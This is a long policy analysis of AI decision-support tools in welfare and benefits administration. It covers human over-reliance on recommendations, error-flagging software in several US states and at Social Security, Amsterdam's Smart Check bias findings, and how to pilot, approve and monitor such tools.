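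| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
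| Verdict and confidence | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
| Verdict only | Significantly higher | No significant change |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is implied by that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Showing only the evidence was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy, which was 73.3% compared with 67.3% for people with no help. Showing the quotations, reasoning and verdict together helped most when the AI was right, but most of that benefit disappeared when the AI was wrong.

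Jain and colleagues describe evidence alone as the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing only the verdict arguably did the same, since accuracy when the AI was wrong was lower than with no help, but not significantly. With evidence alone, accuracy in those cases was slightly higher than with no help.

Jain and colleagues found that showing people two opposing cases had no measurable effect compared with giving them no help. This seems to conflict with the German study because Sekwenz and colleagues compared their for-and-against display with a recommendation instead. In both experiments, people who saw both sides avoided much of the harm caused by a wrong recommendation with reasons. Jain and colleagues' opposing cases also contained twice as much text as the next-longest display, so people may have ignored them.

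Evidence alone no longer improved accuracy significantly once people had gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, accuracy without help on the difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced it to 70.0%. Caseworkers who have read disability files for years may resemble these practised participants more than the beginners, though none of the participants were professionals.

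Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus worth an hour's pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. Unlike the higher pay in the maze experiments, the bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance.

### Extra hours, ignored advice and empty clicks

A design that adds 30 seconds to each of 100,000 cases adds about 833 staff hours, roughly half a year's work for one full-time employee. The physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, which would add about 1,580 hours for 100,000 cases, although that difference could be due to chance. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 2,560 hours. The radiologists took no longer when they answered first. All the displays that Jain and colleagues tested slowed people down, and those that showed evidence were among the slowest.

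When caseworkers ignore the tool's advice, they can make wrong decisions as well as waste time. Suppose the tool is right on 95% of the 100,000 cases, and caseworkers alone would be right on 80%, both when the tool is right and when it is wrong. The caseworker would be right and the tool wrong in 4,000 cases, while the tool would be right and the caseworker wrong in 19,000.

Suppose that recording a first judgement raises the share of right answers that caseworkers keep when the tool is wrong from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of good corrections that they accept from 70% to 65%. They save 800 right decisions and lose 950. The 5-point drop outweighs the 20-point gain because the tool gives good corrections much more often than bad advice.

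The weight given to each type of error could reverse that result. If the 800 errors prevented are wrongful denials, the 950 errors added are wrongful awards, and a wrongful denial counts five times as much as a wrongful award, the design prevents 4,000 points of harm and adds 950. It would then take about an hour of staff time to prevent each wrongful denial.

These gains depend on caseworkers making a first judgement. Someone with a long queue may soon learn to click "award" on every file to reveal the recommendation. The radiologists' form started with every finding set to "no", so leaving a box untouched counted as an answer. A benefits form should start blank and ask which document the decision is based on. In Marcus's case, a caseworker who has to name a document is more likely to notice that two of them conflict, though naming one would make each case take longer. An agency can check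 whether caseworkers are clicking through by comparing the accuracy of their first judgements with that of caseworkers who have no tool. If the first judgements are much less accurate, caseworkers are probably not reading the files.

### Cases that justify a delay

Asking caseworkers to answer before they see the tool's recommendation is most useful when they can usually reach the right answer alone. In the SNAP experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers got many of the easy questions right on their own, and answering first could have helped them keep those answers when the tool was wrong. On the hard questions, their first answers would mostly have been guesses, which they might then have stuck to even when the tool's advice was good.

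Marcus's claim is a good candidate for withholding or delaying the recommendation, because an experienced caseworker can weigh two medical reports, the tool could plausibly be wrong, and a mistaken refusal would do serious harm. For a calculation such as Ruth's net income, it makes more sense to show the tool's steps immediately, since the caseworker can check each one and the tool is unlikely to get the arithmetic wrong.

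If the agency saved time by delaying only the recommendations to refuse, caseworkers would soon learn that a delay means "refuse". The agency should instead choose which cases to delay using something it knows before the tool makes its recommendation, such as whether the medical reports conflict. If 20,000 of the 100,000 cases met that criterion, delaying each by 30 seconds would take about 167 hours, compared with 833 hours for delaying them all.

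An agency could also use the tool's confidence to decide when to withhold its recommendation. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of people who saw only the evidence. This combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. An agency that requires a person to decide every case could show confident recommendations immediately and only the evidence for the others. But a tool can be confident and wrong, such as when it applies a rule correctly to a mistyped date of birth, and caseworkers would see those recommendations immediately too.

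If delaying the recommendation would take too long, the agency can at least put the documents before it on the screen. The Colorado child-welfare teams used a similar order, with the caller's account before the risk score, but their trial didn't test how much the order contributed to the results.

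## Checking the caseworker's own decision

An agency can let Marcus's caseworker decide without a recommendation, instead of giving her a delayed one, and then have software check her decision. She can't anchor on advice she hasn't seen, and the software interrupts her only when it detects a possible error.

Pre-payment review, one of the three main kinds of check, compares a caseworker's decision with the records behind it and flags likely errors before the benefit is paid. In Ruth's case, it might flag that the caseworker entered no medical costs even though the file contains pharmacy receipts.

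Quality-checking software reviews a draft decision and lists its likely defects. If a caseworker writes in a draft that Marcus can't sit for more than 20 minutes but concludes that he can do seated work all day, the software can flag the contradiction. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has such a tool, called Insight.

A tool can also prompt the caseworker to ask a question she has missed, such as who pays the $250 towards Ruth's debt. It has to do this before she decides, while she can still collect facts. Colorado tested a tool like this for unemployment claims.

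### How many flags are right

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 determinations and 10% of them are wrong. A pre-payment review flags 70% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones.

| | Wrong determinations | Right determinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 1,350 | 2,050 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 7,650 | 7,950 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Only 700 of the 2,050 flags, or 34%, are sound. The tool is far more likely to flag a wrong determination than a right one, but there are nine times as many right ones. If e is the share of determinations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the tool flags and f the share of right ones that it flags, then

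**share of flags that are sound = eh ÷ (eh + (1 − e)f)**

Staff therefore have to check each flag. At ten minutes a flag, that takes about 342 hours, or roughly half an hour for every real error. If staff correct all 700 flagged errors but wrongly change a decision in response to one false alarm in ten, they create 135 new errors. The number of wrong determinations then falls from 1,000 to 435.

Caseworkers who give in to only one false alarm in ten are doing well. In a false alarm, the caseworker was right and the tool wrong, so this is an RSR of 90%. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues had an RSR of 64.6% and a RAIR of 64.3%. At those rates, staff would correct 450 errors and create 478, so the agency would have slightly fewer errors without the tool. Those physicians were reading a chatbot's answers about skin disease, and benefits staff might respond quite differently to a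 warning about their own work, but an agency can't assume that checking finished decisions will do no harm.

The benefit of the review also depends on the kinds of error. Suppose the 700 corrected errors are all wrongful awards and the 135 new ones are all wrongful denials. If a wrongful award counts as one point of harm and a wrongful denial as five, the review prevents 700 points and adds 675.

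The same tool does worse in an office that makes fewer mistakes. If only 2% of the 10,000 determinations are wrong, the tool raises 1,610 flags, of which 140 are correct. Staff who changed a correct decision in response to one false alarm in ten would create 147 errors, more than the 140 they could fix by acting on every correct flag. A vendor's results from a state with a high error rate may therefore be of little use in predicting how the tool will perform in a state with a low one, and a tool that works well at first may become harmful as the office improves.

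Caseworkers may also become less careful if they expect the software to catch their mistakes. If they made 1,500 errors instead of 1,000, software that misses 30% of errors would miss 450 instead of 300.

### What a flag has to show

If a flag reads only "high risk of error", the caseworker has to redo the whole case to check it. In the example, two out of three such flags are false alarms, so she may soon stop checking them. To check a flag quickly, she needs to see which field may be wrong, the document that conflicts with it, the rule that applies and the amount the household would get if the flag were right.

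| Part of the flag | Ruth's missing medical deduction | What the caseworker can check |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Medical costs: $0 | Whether she left the entry blank by mistake |
| Document | Pharmacy receipts for $178 a month, with a link to the pages | Whether the receipts are Ruth's and the total is right |
| Rule | A member aged 60 or over may deduct medical costs above $35 a month | Whether Ruth is old enough |
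| Recalculated amount | $208 a month instead of $144 | Whether the correction raises or lowers the benefit, and by how much |

The same four parts help the caseworker reject a false alarm. Suppose the tool flags the $250 on the bank statement as undeclared income. If the flag quotes the rule on cash gifts, she can see that the rule doesn't fit payments to a bank. If the flag reads only "possible undeclared income, $208 at risk", she has nothing to check it against, and if she accepts it, Ruth's household loses its whole benefit.

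The tool would also record that $208 as a potential overpayment, although the state owes it to the family. A total of "potential errors" can therefore include money that people are entitled to, and every false alarm increases the total.

### Searching only for overpayments

An agency under pressure to reduce overpayments may set its tool to look only for those. Suppose the 1,000 wrong determinations consist of 600 wrongful awards and 400 wrongful denials. A tool that looks for both kinds of error finds 70% of each, while a tool that looks only for overpayments finds 70% of the wrongful awards and none of the wrongful denials. Assume each tool also raises 1,350 false alarms, and that staff correct every real error the tool finds but wrongly change a correct decision in response to one false alarm in ten.

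With the two-way search, about half of the 135 new errors are wrongful awards and the rest are wrongful denials. With the search for overpayments, all 135 are wrongful denials, because every false alarm is a prompt to cut or refuse a benefit.

| | Wrongful awards | Wrongful denials | All errors | Harm if a denial counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
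| Search in both directions | 248 | 187 | 435 | 1,183 |
| Search for overpayments only | 180 | 535 | 715 | 2,855 |

Searching only for overpayments reduces errors by more than a quarter but does more harm than no review. A more precise tool would do better, because with these weights the search does more harm than no review only if it leads to more than 84 new wrongful denials.

An agency can create the same imbalance without setting the software to look for overpayments. If the software reviews only cases the agency is about to pay, it can't find a household that the caseworker refused by mistake. It can still find underpayments among approved cases, such as Ruth's missing deduction, but only if someone has programmed it to look for them.

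Stricter checks can shut out eligible people even when no AI is involved. Arizona vetted SNAP cases more strictly after Congress changed the program, and analysts say people who qualified lost benefits as a result, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance for millions*. One mother of four needed eight months to get her benefits back. Arizona had also cut staff, so the stricter vetting can't explain the whole drop in its caseload.

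### SNAP tools in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia

All three states have paid for software that looks for errors in SNAP cases, and the law that will charge states for high error rates gives others a reason to do the same. Most of the published results come from officials and a vendor. Rebecca Plevin investigated the tools for Proof News in *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*. Marketplace summarises the investigation and calls the systems untested. Blake's Newsweek article, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, relays many of Plevin's findings.

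Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a state Senate subcommittee in March that the department had done 17,500 case reads with it in three months.

Knezek also said that the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, but reports differ on how many reads that covers. Michigan Public ties the sum to about 1,500 reads, or roughly $100 per read, while Blake ties it to all 17,500, or less than $9 per read. Neither account gives the number of errors that staff confirmed. State officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly.

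Knezek described the goal as scanning every case before the money goes out, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), but a refused household has no payment to scan. He also said the department could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although payment errors are usually honest mistakes. He said small households produce the most errors, while large households produce the most expensive ones. A state's payment error rate is based on dollars, so a department that wants to lower it has a reason to check large families most closely.

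The department also uses software to read documents such as pay stubs, and a person can verify the result. If that software misread a figure and MiCARA relied on the same reading, the two would agree and nobody would get a warning. The published accounts don't specify whether MiCARA checks the original document.

The ACLU of Michigan has requested records on the tool. One of its attorneys told Michigan Public that the group wants evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. Michigan has reason to publish a false-alarm rate. States Newsroom reports that the state's auditor reviewed 22,000 fraud findings from MiDAS, Michigan's earlier unemployment system, and found that 93% did not involve fraud.

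Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the company SAS. According to SAS (2026), the software scores the state's benefit determinations each month so that staff can start with those most likely to be wrong and those with the most money at stake. SAS says that in the first two months, caseworkers investigating the cases identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments. This claim is stronger than Michigan's because staff had investigated the cases rather than just received a warning. But SAS doesn't say how many cases they investigated, so nobody can work out how many flags were false alarms.

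SAS also says its software will help families get the full benefit they qualify for, but it doesn't report any underpayments the tool has found. The product analyses every active SNAP case, but a household the state wrongly refused has no active case to analyse. According to Blake, Nevada says the system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, but it's unclear how the state checked this.

West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027.

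| State | Published result | Who reported it | Figures not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,500 case reads in three months and more than $150,000 in potential errors | A state official | False alarms, confirmed errors, and how many were underpayments |
| Nevada | $130,000 in monthly overpayments, found in the first two months | The vendor | False alarms, cases investigated, and underpayments found |
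| West Virginia | None yet | – | All results |

No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of these tools. Officials in all three states say that the software assists caseworkers and doesn't replace them, and Michigan says that its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision. A buyer can learn from these statements who is accountable, but not whether a busy specialist can tell a false alarm from a real error.

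Florida has approved $4 million for a similar tool. Seven members of Congress called the technology "relatively unproven" in an August letter, according to Blake.

### Social Security's Insight

SSA has published more about its tool, Insight, than any of the three states has about theirs, though its evidence also has large gaps. Someone like Marcus who is refused disability benefits can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal the judge's decision within the agency. Before SSA had Insight, staff could check only a small share of the judges' decisions. In fiscal 2014 and 2015, they reviewed 1.6% of the favourable ones before payment.

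Software can check every decision, as *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) points out. One such program, Insight, reads the text of a decision and flags roughly 30 kinds of problem, mainly contradictions and departures from policy, with a link to the relevant policy for each. It also calculates facts that people easily get wrong, such as the claimant's age at the start and end of the period in question.

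*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the work that made this possible. The appeals office had turned the agency's rules into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision, and it recorded why it sent cases back to judges. It found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. They probably came from shortcuts that usually led to the right result. A reminder should work well for errors like these, because the person who made them already knows the rule.

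Analysts in the appeals office use Insight to review decisions that judges have already made. Decision writers in the hearing offices use it to check their own drafts before a judge issues them.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) summarises an agency study of about 50,000 cases. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Senior staff returned 12.6% of Insight users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases. Users also took 4.7 fewer days per case.

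Analysts chose whether to use Insight, and the more careful ones may have chosen it more often. Insight also didn't work on partially favourable decisions or dismissals, so users and non-users may have handled different kinds of cases. Some of the recorded errors may have been false alarms, so recording more of them doesn't prove better work.

A second agency study found that more than 86% of the flags it checked were correct, much better than the 34% in the example above. But it covered only two of Insight's kinds of flag, and it doesn't show how many errors the software missed. One user told the auditors about a decision that contained several legal errors and no flags.

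The auditors could not tell whether decision writers' use of Insight had improved drafts or reduced the number of cases that came back from appeal. Hearing office staff ran the software 6,636 times between April and August 2018, and SSA counted the flags but never compared the quality of decisions written with and without the tool. By then the agency had spent over $3.4 million on Insight. It accepted the auditors' recommendation to develop measures of whether the software was meeting its goals.

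SSA required writers to use Insight on fully favourable decisions but not on refusals, although it planned to extend the requirement. Starting with awards was arguably reasonable, since claimants who win don't appeal. If a refused claimant appeals, an analyst may run Insight on the decision, but the claimant still has to pursue the appeal and wait for the result. Checking the draft decision might have spared the claimant the appeal and the wait.

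The auditors also surveyed staff, though fewer than half of those invited replied. Of the 274 respondents who had used Insight, 74% found its flags useful and 80% found them accurate. Users' reports about speed differed between offices. In the appeals office, 75 of 204 users said Insight made them faster and 15 said it made them slower. In the hearing offices, seven of 70 said faster and 16 said slower. One user explained that most of the feedback arrived after the case was complete, so fixing a problem meant rewriting part of the decision. A tool could avoid some of this rewriting by checking each part of a draft as the writer finishes it.

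A more basic limit is that Insight can't search the claimant's file for a different date of disability, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Suppose a draft decision refuses Marcus's claim because the March report says he can work sitting down, and never mentions the surgeon's letter from September. The draft doesn't contradict itself, so a tool that reads only the decision could pass it. Catching this error requires comparing the draft with the medical records.

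### The Colorado trial

Checking the file isn't enough if the deciding fact is missing from it. Suppose a worker quits her job and mentions in passing that she was worried about safety. She may qualify for unemployment benefits, but the adjudicator has to ask what happened to find out. If he doesn't, he may wrongly refuse her in a decision that is consistent and supported by everything in the file.

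Magesh and colleagues built their Colorado tool to help with these follow-up questions. They had watched adjudicators copy questions from personal collections, often kept in spreadsheets, and edit them to fit each claim. The tool first suggests topics, such as a disagreement between the worker's account and the employer's. The adjudicator selects topics or adds her own instructions, and the tool drafts questions that she can edit, delete or add to. The researchers trained the tool on 46,000 examples based on the work of some of the state's most experienced adjudicators. It ran entirely within the state's computing system to keep claimants' data there.

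Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 historical claims in which the worker had quit, none of which they had worked on before. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator handled about ten claims a week and alternated between working with and without the tool, so the researchers could compare the same person's work under both conditions. They collected 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

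Six members of the state's quality staff and senior management then compared drafts for the same claim side by side and judged which would be better to send, without knowing who or what had written them. They made 1,598 comparisons among four kinds of draft: those written by adjudicators with the tool, those by adjudicators alone, those by the tool alone, and the questions the state had actually sent when it first handled the claim.

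All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Five rated its draft questions very good or excellent. The adjudicators disagreed about its effect on their speed, and only half thought it saved time.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per draft, with and without the tool | 4 seconds shorter with it, which could easily be chance |
| Questions per draft | 4.3 with the tool, 3.8 without |
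| Claims on which the adjudicator asked anything | 87% in both groups |
| Quality, adjudicators with the tool against adjudicators alone | No clear difference in 750 comparisons |
| Quality, tool alone against the historical questions | Reviewers preferred the tool in 54% of 90 comparisons and the historical questions in 31% |
| Quality, adjudicators alone against the historical questions | Reviewers preferred the trial drafts in 56% of 105 comparisons and the historical questions in 26% |

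The tool sped up some claims that were already quick, by confirming that they needed little work. On complicated claims, adjudicators used the time they had saved to edit the tool's draft.

Adjudicators working alone in the trial also beat the historical questions, by a slightly wider margin than the tool did. Without this control group, Colorado would have known only that the tool was popular and that its drafts tended to beat the state's past work, and it might well have bought the tool. Magesh and colleagues write that the tool significantly outperformed the historical questions, but with only 90 comparisons, chance could produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

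The researchers offer three explanations for why adjudicators without the tool did so well. The state's managers had helped choose the participants, who may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator. The participants also worked without a backlog, on a screen that gathered the relevant facts in one place. Finally, people often take more care when they know someone is studying them. The researchers argue that the tool would probably help in ordinary conditions, especially when a surge in claims forces an agency to hire inexperienced staff. That's plausible, but the trial didn't create those conditions, and rushed staff might edit the tool's drafts less carefully.

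The only gain in quality came from two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics. They asked an average of 1.1 more questions per draft when they used it. In 96 comparisons, reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool to drafts that adjudicators had written alone. Their unaided work had been weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool.

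If this result holds up, the tool could make outcomes depend less on who handles a claim. But the 96 comparisons cover the work of only two people, so they're weak evidence about other adjudicators. The researchers also formed this group from the adjudicators' own answers about how much the tool had helped, so it's not surprising that the group benefited more. They suggest that the tool may benefit less experienced staff, but they didn't divide the adjudicators by experience. A trial with new recruits could test this directly.

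Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. Adjudicators sent the tool's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it entirely, and reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the originals. This shows that the adjudicators were paying attention. However, the researchers planted no omissions, so the study doesn't show whether adjudicators would notice if the tool left out an important topic.

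The trial also did not follow any claim to its end. The claims were historical, so nobody sent the new questions to a worker or an employer. The researchers suggest that later studies measure how many rounds of questions a claim takes, how long it takes to decide and how often people appeal. To learn whether the tool prevents wrongful denials, a study would also have to check whether answers to the tool's extra questions led adjudicators to the right decision.

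## Piloting the tool, approving it and monitoring it

The Colorado trial used old claims, so nobody's benefits depended on it. Before an agency uses a tool on live claims, it should run the tool alongside normal work without letting it affect decisions, then pilot it with random assignment and a rule for when to stop. It should approve the tool only for the types of case where it did well, and keep measuring its performance afterwards. Amsterdam took some of these steps with a model called Smart Check but skipped others, which is partly why accounts of the result still conflict.

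### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every application for social assistance and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the screening. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

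The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact. Staff can see what produced a score without needing a separate method, such as LIME, to approximate it. Smart Check used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The city's entry for the model, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after the model flagged an application: one enforcement employee checked whether it deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the decision. The city also planned work instructions and training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

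In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city to stop the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables from the tool and continued.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the tool processes real applications, but caseworkers don't see its output and it doesn't affect any applicant. Reviewers decide a random sample of the same cases without knowing what the tool recommended. The agency learns how often the tool is wrong on current applicants and how much work the tool's flags would create, but not how staff would respond to them.

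Amsterdam ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The city also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and women. Agencies rarely test their caseworkers for bias, but without that test they can't tell whether a biased model would be worse than the caseworkers.

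Whether a model looks biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
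| Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Judging by the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data needed an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Given this difference, no model that makes mistakes can have equal results for both groups on every measure. The second row equals the third multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation, so if that share differs between groups, equalising one row makes the other unequal.

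The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants looked suspicious and more weight to those in which they were cleared, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and after the retraining that difference grew, which the city had not tested for.

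A silent run should also show whether the threshold suits the real caseload. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases had needed an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. Suppose a model learned from cases of which half needed investigating, and only 7% of real applications do. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1, in the training data. In the real caseload, the odds shrink to

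1.27 × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096

which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of needing an investigation, the threshold would have to be about 0.94. This is only an illustration, since the share that caseworkers flagged isn't the share that needed investigating, but it shows how a threshold that looks reasonable in the laboratory can flag far too many people.

### What the Amsterdam pilot found

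The city used the retrained model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and according to Lighthouse Reports, the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low.

The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. A second silent run of the retrained model on newer applications might have shown this before the model affected anyone.

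The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. That inconclusive result may be compatible with the journalists' figures. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap could easily be due to chance. If both rates were twice as high, chance would be a less convincing explanation.

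The disagreement about performance is harder to resolve. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications in parallel. Neither account describes random assignment. Comparing the summer of 2023 with an earlier period mixes the effect of the model with the effect of any change in who applied.

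In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The council accepted the decision in April 2024. The city's rough estimate was that it had spent €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 on consultants. It had once expected the model to save €2.4 million a year.

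None of the results shows whether the explanations helped. The pilot had no group of staff who saw the label without the reasons, and the published accounts don't include figures for how often the first enforcement employee rejected a wrong flag. An interpretable model made the system easier for outsiders to inspect, which is valuable, but that is different from helping a caseworker catch its errors.

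### Random assignment and a rule for stopping

In a live pilot, the agency should randomly assign cases to usual work, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with an explanation, as in the four-arm test described earlier. If the tool changes how a whole team works, the agency should randomly assign teams instead, because a caseworker may carry habits from one kind of case to another. Code for America's chief executive recommends trying a tool in small counties first, according to Axios. This limits the damage, but small counties may have simpler cases, so the agency still needs a comparison group within or among those counties.

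She also suggests watching for sharp drops in eligibility. That would be a good reason to stop at once, but a tool can do a lot of harm without causing such a drop. The agency therefore also needs a limit on wrongful denials, set before anyone has seen results or has a reputation to protect. Amsterdam's published goals included fewer false positives and less bias, but they didn't specify a number that would end the pilot.

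Suppose caseworkers without the tool wrongly deny 6% of the applicants who qualify, and the agency decides that an increase of three percentage points would be unacceptable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 9%, the agency needs about 1,200 qualifying applicants in each group. With 400 in each, it would miss the rise about two times in three.

The wording of the rule matters as much as the number. If the rule is "stop if the tool is shown to add three points", a harmful tool can pass a small pilot because there are too few cases to show the harm. "Continue only if the results rule out three points" instead requires evidence that the harm is smaller than that. If both groups had rates of 6%, the margin of error with 400 applicants in each group would be 3.3 points, so the tool would not pass yet. With 1,200 in each group, the margin would be 1.9 points and the tool would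 pass.

Reviewers have to re-decide all 2,400 of these cases, which takes 1,200 hours at half an hour each. They should do this while the pilot runs and correct every wrongful denial they find, because the denials affect real applicants. The agency should also name the person who can switch the tool off, and apply separate limits to groups that the silent run showed to be at risk.

### Approval for named case types

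Pilots can become permanent without anyone approving them. According to Buszydlik and colleagues, Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model never officially left the pilot stage, although it led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. The city's Court of Audit found that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system. Both the pilot and the approval should therefore have an owner and an expiry date.

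The approval should also cover only the case types that passed. A tool might do well on net income for households with ordinary wages, as in most of Ruth's calculation, and badly on payments from relatives. The agency can then approve it for ordinary wages and switch off its recommendation for cases with payments from relatives. If the pilot included too few self-employed applicants to judge how well the tool handles them, the approval should exclude them until a later test.

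The agency has tested the tool with only one model, threshold, screen and workload, so it should test again if any of these changes. SNAP's income limits and deductions change every October, so that is a good time to run a fixed set of closed cases through the software again.

Before approving a tool, an agency should also know how many people stand to lose and how much, and an employee should be able to work through a sample decision by hand. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state, told Axios that it had not projected the size of the cuts. For more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

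### Reviewing a random sample

Once the tool is in use, the most informative check is an independent review of randomly chosen decisions. The sample has to include cases that the tool did not flag, because reviewing only flagged cases can reveal false alarms but not the errors that the tool missed. If the agency later retrains the model only on flagged cases, the model will learn mostly about the kinds of people it already flags.

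Agencies should check a separate random sample of denials. If an agency refuses 2,000 people in a quarter and reviewers find that 14 of 200 randomly chosen denials were wrong, the best estimate is 140 wrongful denials, and the plausible range is roughly 85 to 230. As in the earlier tests, reviewers should give their own answer first. They should also phone some of the people refused, since the file may not show why an interview never took place.

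Appeals uncover far fewer wrongful denials, and changes in the number of appeals can mislead. In the example below, which uses invented figures, refusal letters include a precise-looking calculation after the tool is introduced, and fewer people think it is worth objecting.

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 500 | 800 |
| Share of those people who appeal | 10% | 5% |
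| Share of their appeals that succeed | 60% | 60% |
| Denials overturned | 30 | 24 |

An agency that counted successful appeals would report a 20% improvement, even though wrongful denials had risen by 60%. It would not detect the rise from the success rate of appeals either. Appeals are still worth studying individually, because a judge's reason for overturning one denial may apply to hundreds of people who never appealed.

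Unequal treatment can enter at any step, and a single figure for the whole process would not show where, so it helps to follow applicants through each one. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit did this for checks on student grants by separately analysing the risk profile, the manual selection, how far staff followed the algorithm's prediction, and who lodged objections.

### Reading override rates

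Software can count how often staff override the tool, so managers will probably see that figure first. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations to award or refuse, and staff in both override 2% of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that corrected the tool | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions left | 4 | 116 |

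An office with a good tool and attentive staff can have the same override rate as an office with a worse tool and staff who override it more or less at random. The override rate therefore can't distinguish the two, and a target for overrides would only lead staff to click "disagree" more often.

Planted test cases can show how often staff catch wrong recommendations. The agency copies closed cases, changes the identifying details, attaches a wrong recommendation and puts them in the ordinary queue. It also blocks the system from issuing payments or letters for these cases. Staff in Office A would correct about nine in ten of them, and staff in Office B almost none. Caseworkers should know that the queue includes test cases, but not which ones they are. Five test cases per caseworker each quarter are too few to judge one person, but 20 caseworkers would provide 100, enough to estimate the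 office's correction rate to within about ten percentage points.

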